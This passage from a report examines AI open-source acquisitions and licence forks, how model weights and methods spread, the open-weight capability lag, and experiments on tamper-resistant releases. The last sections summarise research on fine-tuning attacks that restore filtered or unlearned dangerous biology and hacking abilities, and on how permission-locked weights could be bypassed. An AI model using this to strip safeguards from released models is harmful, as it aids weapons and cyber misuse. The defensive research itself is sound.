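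Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face is much larger, at $12.93 billion, as Taha reported on 3 September in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (2026). Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and that developers could choose any models, frameworks, clouds and chips, and would not need Nvidia hardware. The announcement made no commitment on the licences of Hugging Face's own libraries. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

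| Purchase | What the buyer promised | What the licences secure anyway | What rests on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, by Anthropic | MIT licence, the same team, public development | Use and forking of every version already released | The licence of future versions, staffing and direction |
| Astral, by OpenAI (agreed) | Support for the open-source tools | Use and forking of every version already released | The licence of future versions, staffing and direction |
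| Hugging Face, by Nvidia (agreed) | A hub open to all models, chips and clouds | Use and forking of Transformers and other open libraries; rehosting of openly licensed models | The hub's hosting, rules and prices, and future library licences |

The promises matter most for Hugging Face, because its hub is a service. The Apache licence on Transformers lets a competitor fork the library, but the fork wouldn't come with the three million models people have uploaded to the hub, or the web addresses that many programs use to fetch them. Someone could copy many of those models to another site, but the licences on some forbid it, and the storage would be expensive.

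Nvidia already owns SchedMD, which it bought in December 2025. SchedMD develops Slurm, another piece of AI infrastructure, which divides the work on large computer clusters among their users. TechRadar's *Open innovation is the foundation of AI progress* reports that Nvidia promised to keep Slurm neutral between hardware makers. The purchase worried AI specialists, and the Justice Department has examined it. Slurm's licence, the GPL, lets users fork it but doesn't require anyone to write good support for AMD's next chip.

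### What a fork has to supply for itself

Astral's Douglas Creager argued that such purchases were little cause for worry because the tools have a permissive licence, so in the worst case the community could fork them and carry on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires Astral to bring Python's most popular dev tools*. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, discussed that argument and noted that OpenAI had little experience owning open-source projects. A Python developer in the forum thread *OpenAI to acquire Astral* agreed that the licence allowed a fork, but thought Astral was putting in far more paid development time than any fork could get.

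The licence gives people a lasting right to the code, but a project also needs maintainers who understand it and have time to answer reports and review changes. OpenTofu shows that newcomers can learn a large codebase, though employers paid most of its regular contributors while they learned it.

Security fixes can be difficult for a fork. A flaw in code that predates the split may affect both versions. If the owner fixes its version first and the new licence forbids copying the fix, the fork's maintainers have to understand the flaw and write their own repair while attackers read the owner's public patch.

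A fork also needs a new name, because copyright licences generally don't grant trademark rights, and Apache 2.0 expressly excludes them. This is why none of the three forks in the table kept the original name. A fork of uv would have to persuade millions of users that a package with a different name was the real successor, while the usual installation command still installed OpenAI's version.

An owner can also restrict how software is built and distributed without changing its licence. Most people install finished packages, which somebody has to build and test for each operating system and type of chip, then pay to host. Foster gives three examples of such restrictions. Perforce moved the development of Puppet, a tool for managing servers, into private, which led to a fork called OpenVox. After Broadcom bought VMware, it put Bitnami's ready-to-run software images behind a paywall. Buoyant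 put the stable releases of Linkerd, a networking program, behind a paywall and left the rest of the project open.

AI tools may be making some of this cheaper. In July 2026 Willison described how Bun's developers had used coordinated AI agents to rewrite the program in the language Rust, which would have cost an estimated $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. A fork with a modest sponsor could afford that. But Bun's developers knew exactly what the program was supposed to do, and Anthropic didn't charge them for the computing.

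### Why a ban on frontier training would not be open source

The owners in these cases restricted competitors. A developer worried about AI might want to restrict a purpose instead, with a licence clause that forbids using the software for frontier AI development.

A licence that forbids training very large models does not meet the Open Source Definition. The definition's sixth criterion bars licences from excluding fields of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples. Training a model is a use of the program, just as genetic research is. Use-restricted model licences such as CreativeML OpenRAIL-M fail for the same reason. The criterion makes no exception for good motives, because every author could then exclude work they thought dangerous, and a company using a thousand libraries would have to check its plans against each library's list of banned uses.

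Narrowing the clause so that it allowed AI research in general and stopped only training runs above some limit wouldn't help much, because the criterion protects use in a field. A rule that allowed genetic research on mice but not on people would still restrict genetic research. A clause naming particular laboratories would conflict with the fifth criterion, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups.

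The clause breaks the definition, so the author cannot accurately call the software open source, but can still legally publish it, as Hugging Face did with TGI. In practice, the clause makes the software harder to distribute and adopt, because some institutions rely on the definition or on similar rules. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has the same rule in its guidelines and could not include the software in its main collection. Many companies let engineers install anything under a standard open licence but send everything else to a lawyer.

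### PyTorch with a frontier clause

If the next version of PyTorch forbade its use for training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that also appears in some AI laws, the restriction would affect only a few laboratories with the largest budgets. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have been well under the limit, even if the chips had run at top speed for all 2.1 million H100 hours of its training.

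PyTorch belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, and several companies that train frontier models or sell chips for them are members. They would be unlikely to approve the clause. If they did, the BSD licence would allow the foundation to combine existing code with new code on stricter terms without asking past contributors, as long as it kept their notices.

If a new version of PyTorch came out under a more restrictive licence, nothing would change on release day for a laboratory already running PyTorch. It could continue a training run of any size on its copy of the last BSD version. It could also copy the old code from the new version, because that code would remain under BSD. Only the additions would be off limits, and the laboratory could write its own code for the same functions.

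If PyTorch's licence changed, a fork would probably follow within weeks. PyTorch resembles Redis more than Terraform, because engineers at many companies contribute to it and could take their knowledge to a fork. Valkey, the Redis fork, got through its first year with 52 regular contributors. PyTorch is bigger and more complicated, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could pay for a team several times that size. Each laboratory could also maintain a private fork without cooperating with the others, and some large companies already keep their own modified versions.

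The last BSD version of PyTorch would become outdated faster than an old database would, because new chips need new code. PyTorch added support for Nvidia's Blackwell generation in version 2.7, in April 2025, and anyone using an older version had to upgrade or write that support themselves. If support for Nvidia's next generation went only into the restricted version, the fork's developers would have to write their own. Nvidia would have a strong commercial reason to help, since the laboratories using the fork would be among its largest customers. If Nvidia refused, or a government stopped it from helping, the laboratories would be in serious difficulty. But that difficulty would come from Nvidia's control of its chips and CUDA, and Nvidia could cause it whether or not PyTorch's licence had a restrictive clause.

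Enforcement would also be weak. The owners of the new code could sue a laboratory that used it in a forbidden training run, but they would first have to learn which software the laboratory had used inside a private data centre, and they couldn't reliably tell that from the finished model. A laboratory that feared a lawsuit could switch to the fork or to Google's library JAX.

The clause would cause more trouble for other people than for the frontier laboratories. A hospital training a small model to read scans would be far below the limit, but its lawyers might have approved PyTorch because it was under BSD and would have to review it again. The maintainers of vLLM and Transformers would have to choose between two versions of PyTorch or test against both. Volunteers might stop sending fixes because they were unsure what they were agreeing to, as Chaumond found with TGI. The frontier laboratories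 would lose some engineering time to the fork, perhaps a few months if the split coincided with a new generation of chips.

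## Measurements of how copies, licence terms and methods spread

A licence clause against frontier training could restrain only people who kept it attached to the software when they passed it on. Nobody seems to have measured how often people keep licence terms attached to software like PyTorch, but several research groups have measured this for AI models on Hugging Face. Others have counted downloads of those models or timed how long competitors took to match a new capability. These studies cover far more cases than the accounts of LLaMA and WizardLM-2, but they miss any copy or method that never reached a public website.

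### Downloads and derivatives

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked downloads of about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for six large publishers up to July 2025, and they then recorded each model's total daily with their own program. By March 2026 the models had reached 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million and Meta's Llama models for 476 million. The table gives the download counts for some individual models on 23 May 2026.

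| Model | Publisher | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Alibaba | 2 billion | 206.8 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 8 billion | 152.4 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion | 68.3 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion | 37.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 24.8 million |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Meta | 405 billion | 20.6 million |

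These figures count every request for a model's files, not the people or companies using it. A test server that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads in a year. Automated requests like these inflate the figures especially for small models. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to ten thousand machines adds only one. The figures also leave out the copies that cloud companies keep and downloads from other hubs, such as ModelScope, which have separate counts, and no hub counts copies on private drives.

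Lambert and Brand argue that Hugging Face download counts still agree broadly with other measures of use, but there are exceptions. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was handling 27 per cent of the text that leading open models processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. Its Hugging Face downloads reflected little of this use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's complete download history since June 2020 and a more precise measure than the raw counts, but it still doesn't cover activity outside Hugging Face.

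Early download figures matter most to a publisher who hopes to withdraw a model quickly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B had 822,000 downloads in its first week, an average of nearly 5,000 an hour. Even if only one request in a hundred came from someone new who kept the files, about 50 more people would have obtained a copy each hour. Microsoft left WizardLM-2 online for several hours before withdrawing it.

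Many people also get a model from someone other than its publisher. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a small group of models released under Apache 2.0. By 22 April 2026 its developers had counted about 33,000 downloads from their own pages and 63,600 from pages where volunteers had reposted the models, mostly in compressed formats for ordinary computers. If the developers had deleted their pages, the sources of two thirds of the downloads would have stayed online. One volunteer, bartowski, supplied nearly half of the total, so if Hugging Face had removed that account's copies, it would have taken down the source of more downloads than the developers could have by deleting the originals. These are one developer's rounded figures, published as evidence of popularity, and the proportions may differ for famous models.

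Hugging Face also lets people who upload a modified model name its parent, so researchers can count derivatives. By February 2026 Qwen was the parent of 69 per cent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked. Llama's share, which had peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, had fallen to 11 per cent. The count misses derivatives whose uploaders didn't name a parent, and Lambert and Brand leave out compressed re-uploads and models with five or fewer downloads.

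Llama's decline on OpenRouter was even steeper. Its share of the text that open models processed there fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, although "zero" only means that no Llama model was among the ten most used. Meta had not withdrawn anything, and users had moved to newer models. For ordinary users, a better replacement seems to reduce use of an old model more than deletion does. A replacement wouldn't discourage someone who wants the old model because that model lacks a safeguard.

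### Licence labels on derivative models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative. The licence label differed in 14.98 per cent of the pairs, or about 48,000. They then looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that best fitted the direction of these changes, and found that about 84 per cent ran from an earlier licence to a later one. The first eight licences, including Google's Gemma licence and several versions of the Llama licence, all restrict use in some way.

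The 84 per cent figure does not measure how often terms were loosened, because the ordering places MIT before the GPL and so counts a switch from MIT to the GPL, which adds conditions. The label changed in 14.98 per cent of all pairs, so the share with loosened labels cannot be higher than that. But many parents already had permissive licences with few conditions to remove, and the rate could be much higher among parents with real restrictions.

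Gemma is a clear example of licence conditions being lost in derivatives. Its licence bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When the licence label on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which bans those uses. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness may also explain some of the changes, since about 30 per cent of derivatives have a description page containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

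### Licence terms in applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into the applications that use them. From records of 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets, they chose the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned these models and analysed the code to confirm that it loaded them, which left 136,375 repositories. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the repositories that loaded it.

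They found a conflict in 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links from models to applications where they could classify both licences. In 85 per cent of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4 per cent of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to an application with the same kind of licence, compared with 25.3 per cent for copyleft models.

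The result depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate fell to 3.2 per cent when Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover AI-specific terms, and to 1.1 per cent when they applied the rules from an earlier study. They consider their own rules more accurate because AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms.

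The 35.5 per cent figure is also an unreliable measure of violations, because a repository's licence normally covers only the code its author wrote. If a program under MIT downloads Llama from Meta's page when it runs, the programmer hasn't relicensed Llama, and the user still has to accept Meta's terms to get the weights. The study is good evidence that applications rarely repeat a model's restrictions, but weaker evidence that their developers have broken them.

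The same group later checked whether people meet the much lighter conditions of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. Only 3.2 per cent came with both the full licence text and a copyright notice. For models that had both, 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75 per cent) led to an application that kept the copyright notice.

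Of the GitHub applications, 74.2 per cent had both items for their own code, so programmers don't seem to be careless about licences in general. On Hugging Face the licence is mainly a label on the model's page, whereas GitHub users expect to see a licence file. Big companies were no better than hobbyists. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both items.

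The 2026 sample includes only models whose uploaders, or those of a parent model, named their training data. Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face have named training data, so the sample is not typical of the whole hub. As in the earlier study, an application that only fetches a model may have no duty to reproduce its notice.

### A restriction that has to travel with the model

Suppose the laboratory had released Heron under a licence that forbade using it to build a frontier model. A hobbyist fine-tunes Heron, uploads the result and picks "apache-2.0" from the list of licences. A company that finds this version sees the Apache label and has no reason to suspect a restriction. The company would probably never learn about the original term, and it is doubtful that the laboratory could enforce it against the company, because rights over weights are doubtful in general.

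The risk grows with each generation of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues describe a family of 147 models that descended from one of IBM's Granite models over five generations. If 15 per cent of labels changed at every step, about half would have changed after four steps. This is only an illustration, because the true rate for restrictive licences is unknown and some labels might change back.

A warning on the model's page would not carry over to derivatives much better, because a parent's page is on average about twice as long as its derivative's. Hugging Face could automatically copy a parent's licence label to its derivatives, but Jewitt and colleagues found in 2026 that only 29.6 per cent of models name a parent. A restriction therefore works best on the companies least likely to need it, the careful ones that download from the official page.

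### How long competitors took to match earlier models

OpenGPT-2, an independent version of GPT-2, came out on 22 August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced the original. Its developers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University. They adapted public code from another language model, Grover, and used about $50,000 worth of computing time that Google gave them. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November.

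GPT-3 took longer to match, although OpenAI described it in a detailed paper in May 2020. Meta's OPT-175B, which approved researchers could download, appeared nearly two years later. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier identified the cost of computing and the shortage of skilled engineers as the main obstacles for other developers building similar models.

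For later models, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares results on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. On this benchmark, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, but only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview to produce a capable reasoning model.

| Original | What OpenAI disclosed | Open counterpart | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (February 2019) | Paper and a smaller version | OpenGPT-2 (August 2019) | 6 months |
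| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Detailed paper | OPT-175B (May 2022) | 23 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Test results, almost nothing on method | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | The general approach | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |

Open developers took seven months longer to match GPT-3 than to match GPT-4, even though OpenAI revealed much more about GPT-3. This suggests that publication was not the most important factor, but four cases can't settle the question. The rows also don't all measure the same thing, since OpenGPT-2 copied a design and the later models matched a level of skill. Money and demand had changed a great deal by 2023, and they seem to have made more difference than the details OpenAI didn't publish about GPT-4.

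OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to make the model reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more training and more reasoning time. It didn't publish the training procedure, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model online 69 days later, on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model.

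The 130 days only roughly measure how long OpenAI's secrecy lasted. OpenAI had the method before it announced the product, so its real lead was longer. DeepSeek may also have started similar work before September, in which case the announcement helped it less than the dates suggest. Once DeepSeek published its paper, any other laboratory could read about a method that worked, so OpenAI protected much less by keeping its own version private.

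### The open-weight lag in 2026

Researchers now regularly estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag as D − T, where D is the date an open model comes out and T is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. An earlier estimate put the lag at three months.

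Scores for individual models are much less certain than the average suggests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below the score of GPT-5, from August 2025, and the high end is about level with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

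The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

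The network had no active defenders, and AISI didn't try to maximise the open models' performance. AISI also cautioned that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The formula can't predict this either, because it only measures levels that an open model has already reached. In June, yaroslavvb calculated a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a different index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody yet knew how long that lead would last.

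Newer results on cyber skills favour the closed models a little more. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that, in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

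Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months. The same analysis notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

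### Why the lag does not measure the effect of publishing

The four-month open-weight lag is the time until someone releases the weights of a comparable model. It does not measure how long secrecy protects a method, because other closed laboratories may have caught up long before. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 on its release on 5 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 on 5 March. All three companies reached about the same level within a month, and none had released its model's weights.

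Some of that speed comes from independent rediscovery, since the laboratories read the same earlier research and work on the same problems. Small hints also help. Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview that long reasoning trained by reinforcement learning was worth paying for, which may have saved them more time than a detailed recipe would have. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that proprietary developers frequently adopt techniques from open models, while advances in closed systems inform open research.

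A competitor can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires access to the product but not a description of the method, so withholding a paper doesn't prevent it. OpenAI claimed in January 2025 to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that its web data might contain some. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on cyber tasks. That would make sense if the closed services refused questions about hacking, leaving few answers to copy.

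Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where several leading laboratories are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 2025 and released its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Epoch scored the model at 155.1, almost level with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the model's performance came from the new staff and how much from Meta's spending on chips.

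A shortage of computing power can lengthen the lag even when the method is public, as Cottier found for GPT-3, but it doesn't always. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower.

To isolate the effect of publishing, a researcher would need to compare similar methods, some published and some kept secret, using the dates when each competitor first got them to work. Companies rarely disclose those dates. The current estimates are still useful to someone planning for a capability to spread, who needs to know when it will become available and may not care how.

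### Laboratories publish less about their methods

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and mixture of training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important. Google researchers had published the Transformer within weeks of filing for a patent.

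The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates companies on what they disclose about their models, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used revised questions and included new companies, so the true fall may have been smaller. Epoch's table gives an estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4 but none for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. It has estimates for many open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b.

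The decline in publishing is mainly among companies that sell access to closed models. DeepSeek's paper on R1 later appeared in the journal *Nature*, and other Chinese developers still publish technical reports with their weights. If an American laboratory keeps a method secret, a competitor may publish its own version a few months later, and the laboratory cannot withdraw that paper.

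## Experiments on limiting the use of released weights

Before a laboratory releases a model's weights, it can take steps to limit how they are used. It could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. It could train the finished model to resist later attempts to retrain it. It could also release the weights in a locked form that works only while the owner keeps authorising it. None of these measures can recall a model that people already have.

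Researchers measure tamper resistance by how much retraining it takes to restore the missing ability. Retraining, also called fine-tuning, feeds a finished model more text in batches and adjusts its weights after each batch. Each adjustment is a step, and the text is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that refuses to answer questions about dangerous pathogens usually still contains the knowledge, and a little retraining can make it accessible again. If the subject was left out of the model's training data, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving it out makes a large practical difference.

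The researchers filtered out biology text that could be relevant to biological weapons. For safety, they targeted fairly harmless "proxy" knowledge, as measured by a public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects and searched the training data for them. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4 per cent of the main training data. A weaker version used a small classifier in the final stage of training to keep harmless documents that the term search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the models.

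O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. On the original WMDP-Bio test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and added a harder format that never presented the options together. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance.

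The main experiment retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best defences added after training. Longer attacks were not tested, so it is not known whether or when the resistance would fail. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a well-meaning user might do, did not restore the missing knowledge.

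Filtering had no observed effect on unrelated abilities, including general knowledge outside biology, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. But the filters removed many harmless documents, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could affect behaviour that standard tests don't cover. Their models were weaker than other open models of similar size and weren't trained as chatbots.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models performed well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this, but no defence they tested worked when someone both retrained the model and supplied the text.

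It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. Casper and colleagues, whose 2026 review shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, reply that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

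The 10,000 steps may not be much of an obstacle either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps cost perhaps tens of dollars. Good training text may be harder to get, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But that expense protects a model only until somebody publishes a suitable dataset, which others could then copy as easily as they copy weights.

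### Which abilities a filter can remove

Filtering training data seems to work better for technical knowledge than for general behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost any part of the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

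Results also depend on how a developer builds the filter. Casper and colleagues cite tests of gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and note that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. Filtering out hacking knowledge is especially awkward because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Removing it might also make the model worse at the programming work customers pay for.

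More precise filters could reduce this damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents wastes good text. Researchers have tried removing individual tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The filter reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). This result is encouraging, but the largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

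Some developers already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. According to the 2026 work on protein models, retraining Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities, and nobody had yet established how well filtered biological models resist tampering.

### Training a finished model to resist retraining

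Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, so a developer with a finished model needs another method. Some defences simulate attacks during training and reward the model for withstanding them. Others, known as unlearning, try to erase what a model has already learned about a subject.

These defences have performed much worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples or steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning in recent studies.

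One likely explanation is that later training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. Comparisons between defences are also unreliable because each research team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

### Why missing information is no guarantee

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the reasoning behind both filtering and unlearning. It used mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one thing reveals about another, which is zero if the two are independent. It showed that a model can contain zero information about a task and still learn it almost immediately.

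Their simplest example is a model with one weight, *a*, which it multiplies by an input *x* of either 1 or −1. The correct answer is *x*. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0, its output is always 0, which gives no information about the answer. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model then gets every answer right. A guarantee based only on missing information would have to cover this model too, so it could never provide more than one training step of resistance.

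Most of the experiments used small models. In one, Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and needed 280 steps to restore it. They needed only 25 steps with a version of the model that had different weights but identical outputs. This comparison is based on a single run.

They also tested the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, with three runs of 293 steps for each version. The table gives accuracy on the material used for retraining and on questions held back from it.

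| Model | Median steps to 60% accuracy on retraining material | Final accuracy on retraining material | Final accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent version | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, equivalent version | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The equivalent version of the filtered model lost its resistance on the retraining material. Another equivalent version made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous text. The number of steps a model withstands therefore depends partly on the form in which the developer releases it, and an attacker can change that form.

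Rosati and colleagues at one point call the *Deep Ignorance* results "simply artifacts" of that form, which their data don't fully support. They ran only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study. They also compared a faster version of the filtered model with the unfiltered model as released. On the held-back questions, which better test what a model has learned, the faster filtered model still scored six points lower, though scores varied by several points between runs.

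Elsewhere the paper limits its conclusion to these runs and says that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack. The mathematical result applies to guarantees for models of any size, but it doesn't show that a large frontier model would recover a missing ability quickly. The experiments included no models larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

### Weights that need the owner's permission

Some licences reserve a right to restrict a model remotely, but an ordinary weights file gives the owner no way to do this. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a release format that would. Before each use, the user's computer sends the owner a short code derived from the input, and the owner returns a token that is valid only for that input. Without a valid token, the model gives poor answers. The owner could withdraw permission by no longer issuing tokens.

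But the user has the whole file and can study and change it. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check to be tied so closely to the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. They also prove that no such scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because those answers can be used to train a substitute. The number of answers sufficient for this grows roughly as *d*/ε², where *d* measures the model's complexity and ε is the acceptable error. An owner worried about copying would have to limit how many answers even paying customers receive.

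| How the owner enforces permission | What the owner must rely on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the check within the software | Nobody working out the disguise | No provable security |
| Run the model in a protected part of a chip | The chip's maker and design | Special hardware and slower use |
| Compute on encrypted data | Standard cryptographic assumptions | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
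| Hide secret "fingerprints" in the model | Companies fearing a financial penalty | Detects unauthorised use only afterwards |

Cheng and colleagues tested only the fingerprint method in practice. They trained a model of about seven billion parameters to give secret responses to about 1,000 secret prompts, with little loss of accuracy. An inspector can send these prompts to a company's public service and check whether the company reported using the model. If the company hides 10 per cent of its requests, 30 tests have about a 96 per cent chance of catching it. The method can't detect someone who runs the model privately, and the model keeps working whether or not its use is detected.

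*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which permission to use part of a model can expire or be revoked. The main model runs on ordinary graphics processors, but specialist knowledge is kept in an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The adapter runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Its owner can let a customer use it until a set date or for a set number of requests. If the owner revokes permission, the protected area refuses further requests. The owner can also order it to erase the adapter and return a signed confirmation.

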